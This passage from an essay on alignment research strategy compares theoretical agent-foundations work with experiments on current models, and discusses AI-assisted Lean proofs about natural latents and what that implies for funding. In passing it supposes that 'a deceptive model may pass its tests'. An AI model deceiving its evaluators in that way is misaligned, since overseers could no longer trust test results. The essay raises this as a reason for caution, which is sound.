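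*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues more generally that if nothing can reduce the danger soon, a researcher should choose a long project even if it probably won't be finished in time. This follows from the model, because a 25% chance of finishing something useful is better than any chance of finishing something useless. But the conclusion depends on the quick projects being nearly worthless. With a five-year median, an experiment is the better choice if its p × v is more than a third of the theory's.

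### The case for experiments on current models

Leopold Aschenbrenner put the opposing case bluntly in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He was discussing Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher who was looking for mathematical arguments about how models behave. Aschenbrenner observed that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often with crude tricks, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. History gives this view some support, but improvements in capability are easier to check than improvements in safety. A developer can see when a model writes better code, whereas a deceptive model may pass its tests.

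*Timelines to what?* summarises Greenblatt's argument that if powerful AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the danger, and researchers already know roughly which companies and techniques will be involved. If it arrives late, the argument goes, governments and many more researchers will have joined in, and work done now may concern the wrong kind of system. One reader of Ord's essay added that research aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while research aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

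Theorists have a partial answer, because they often try to prove results that hold for any agent, however it is built. Such results would survive a change of technology better than a method designed for today's language models. But a general result may not be useful. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one critic accepted that the mathematics of natural abstractions might be correct and might fit the physical world, but thought it extremely unlikely that an advanced AI would rely on those abstractions heavily enough for people to redirect its goals through them. If the critic is right, a theorem could be proved in time and still have almost no value for alignment.

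The same critic thought theorists had no reliable way to tell whether they were heading towards anything practical. Alex Altair, another LTFF recipient, defends the field in *Agent foundations*, arguing that decades of ordinary life and many conversations with other researchers have given him enough information about agents. He compares his subject to computer science. Once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they could make progress on important questions without checking their results against the world.

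Altair's comparison shows that pure reasoning can be very productive after someone has found the right definition. The theory of agents doesn't yet have a definition that most researchers accept, so this is the stage when studying real systems would help most.

### Proofs, definitions and AI assistance

AI has begun to speed up some theoretical work, including Wentworth's. In 2025 he and David Lorell offered prizes for solving two problems about natural latents. One concerned their conjecture that wherever a "stochastic" natural latent exists, a "deterministic" one exists too, with errors of a similar size. The stochastic definition is looser because it allows a latent to contain some randomness of its own, whereas the observed data fix the value of a deterministic latent.

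They spent most of four months on the problem and announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025). One step turned out to be invalid, and they could not repair it. A year later, after about two months of work, Lorell proved the result in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026). Language models wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The same summer, Grisha Pochuev settled the other prize problem by finding a counterexample, also with heavy use of language models and Lean.

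Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't confirm that the theorem is the one the researchers had in mind. A reader of Lorell's announcement warned that AI sometimes proves a subtly different statement. Another person had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and Lorell's proof worked for that version too with a little extra code. This settled what the theorem says but left open whether natural latents are a good description of human concepts, and how to divide a forest into parts before looking for a natural latent.

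Other evidence from 2026 suggests a similar difference between proving things and deciding what to prove. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted in March, one of Lorell's collaborators said that language models were good at finding known facts and writing code, but almost always useless for anything new. By the summer, Wentworth said they were speeding up important parts of the pair's work, although the models' ideas about what to try next were still mostly useless. Pixton (2026), in *LLMs in math 2026*, wrote that language models probably became a net help to his understanding of mathematics in 2026, though only a small one. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found from public results alone that mathematical discovery had sped up "somewhat".

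Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) discusses First Proof, a test that gives AI systems problems from mathematical research. It repeats the test designers' warning that most research consists of working out what the question is. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and he hopes that a large amount of such research would then help to automate conceptual work safely. In 2026, the researcher David Africa tentatively estimated that well-defined theoretical work would be automated six to 12 months later than machine learning experiments. He concluded that funders of theory should expect to need human researchers for longer.

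In the model, the effect of AI depends on what else it speeds up. The table starts from the five-year median and shows the effect of AI halving some of the times involved.

| What AI speeds up | Theory | Experiment | Median deadline | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 2 years | 5 years | 3.0 |
| Theory only | 5 years | 2 years | 5 years | 1.5 |
| Theory and experiments | 5 years | 1 year | 5 years | 1.7 |
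| Experiments only | 10 years | 1 year | 5 years | 3.5 |
| Theory, experiments and AI development | 5 years | 1 year | 2.5 years | 3.0 |

The last row gives a reason not to be too reassured by AI's help with mathematics. If the same systems also bring the deadline closer, theory may gain nothing relative to experiments. Theory gains only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

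Faster proofs alone may not halve the time it takes to develop a theory. Suppose a ten-year project spends three years on proofs and seven on choosing definitions and questions. If AI made every proof instant, the project would still take seven years, and the multiple would fall only to 2. Instant proofs could cut the project to five years only if proofs took up at least half of it.

A funder could therefore ask applicants how much of the remaining work is proof and how much is deciding what to prove. Once someone has stated a conjecture precisely, proving or disproving it may no longer require a long grant. Wentworth valued Pochuev's counterexample at $300, while the LTFF's last grant to Wentworth, for a year of developing the theory, was $200,000.
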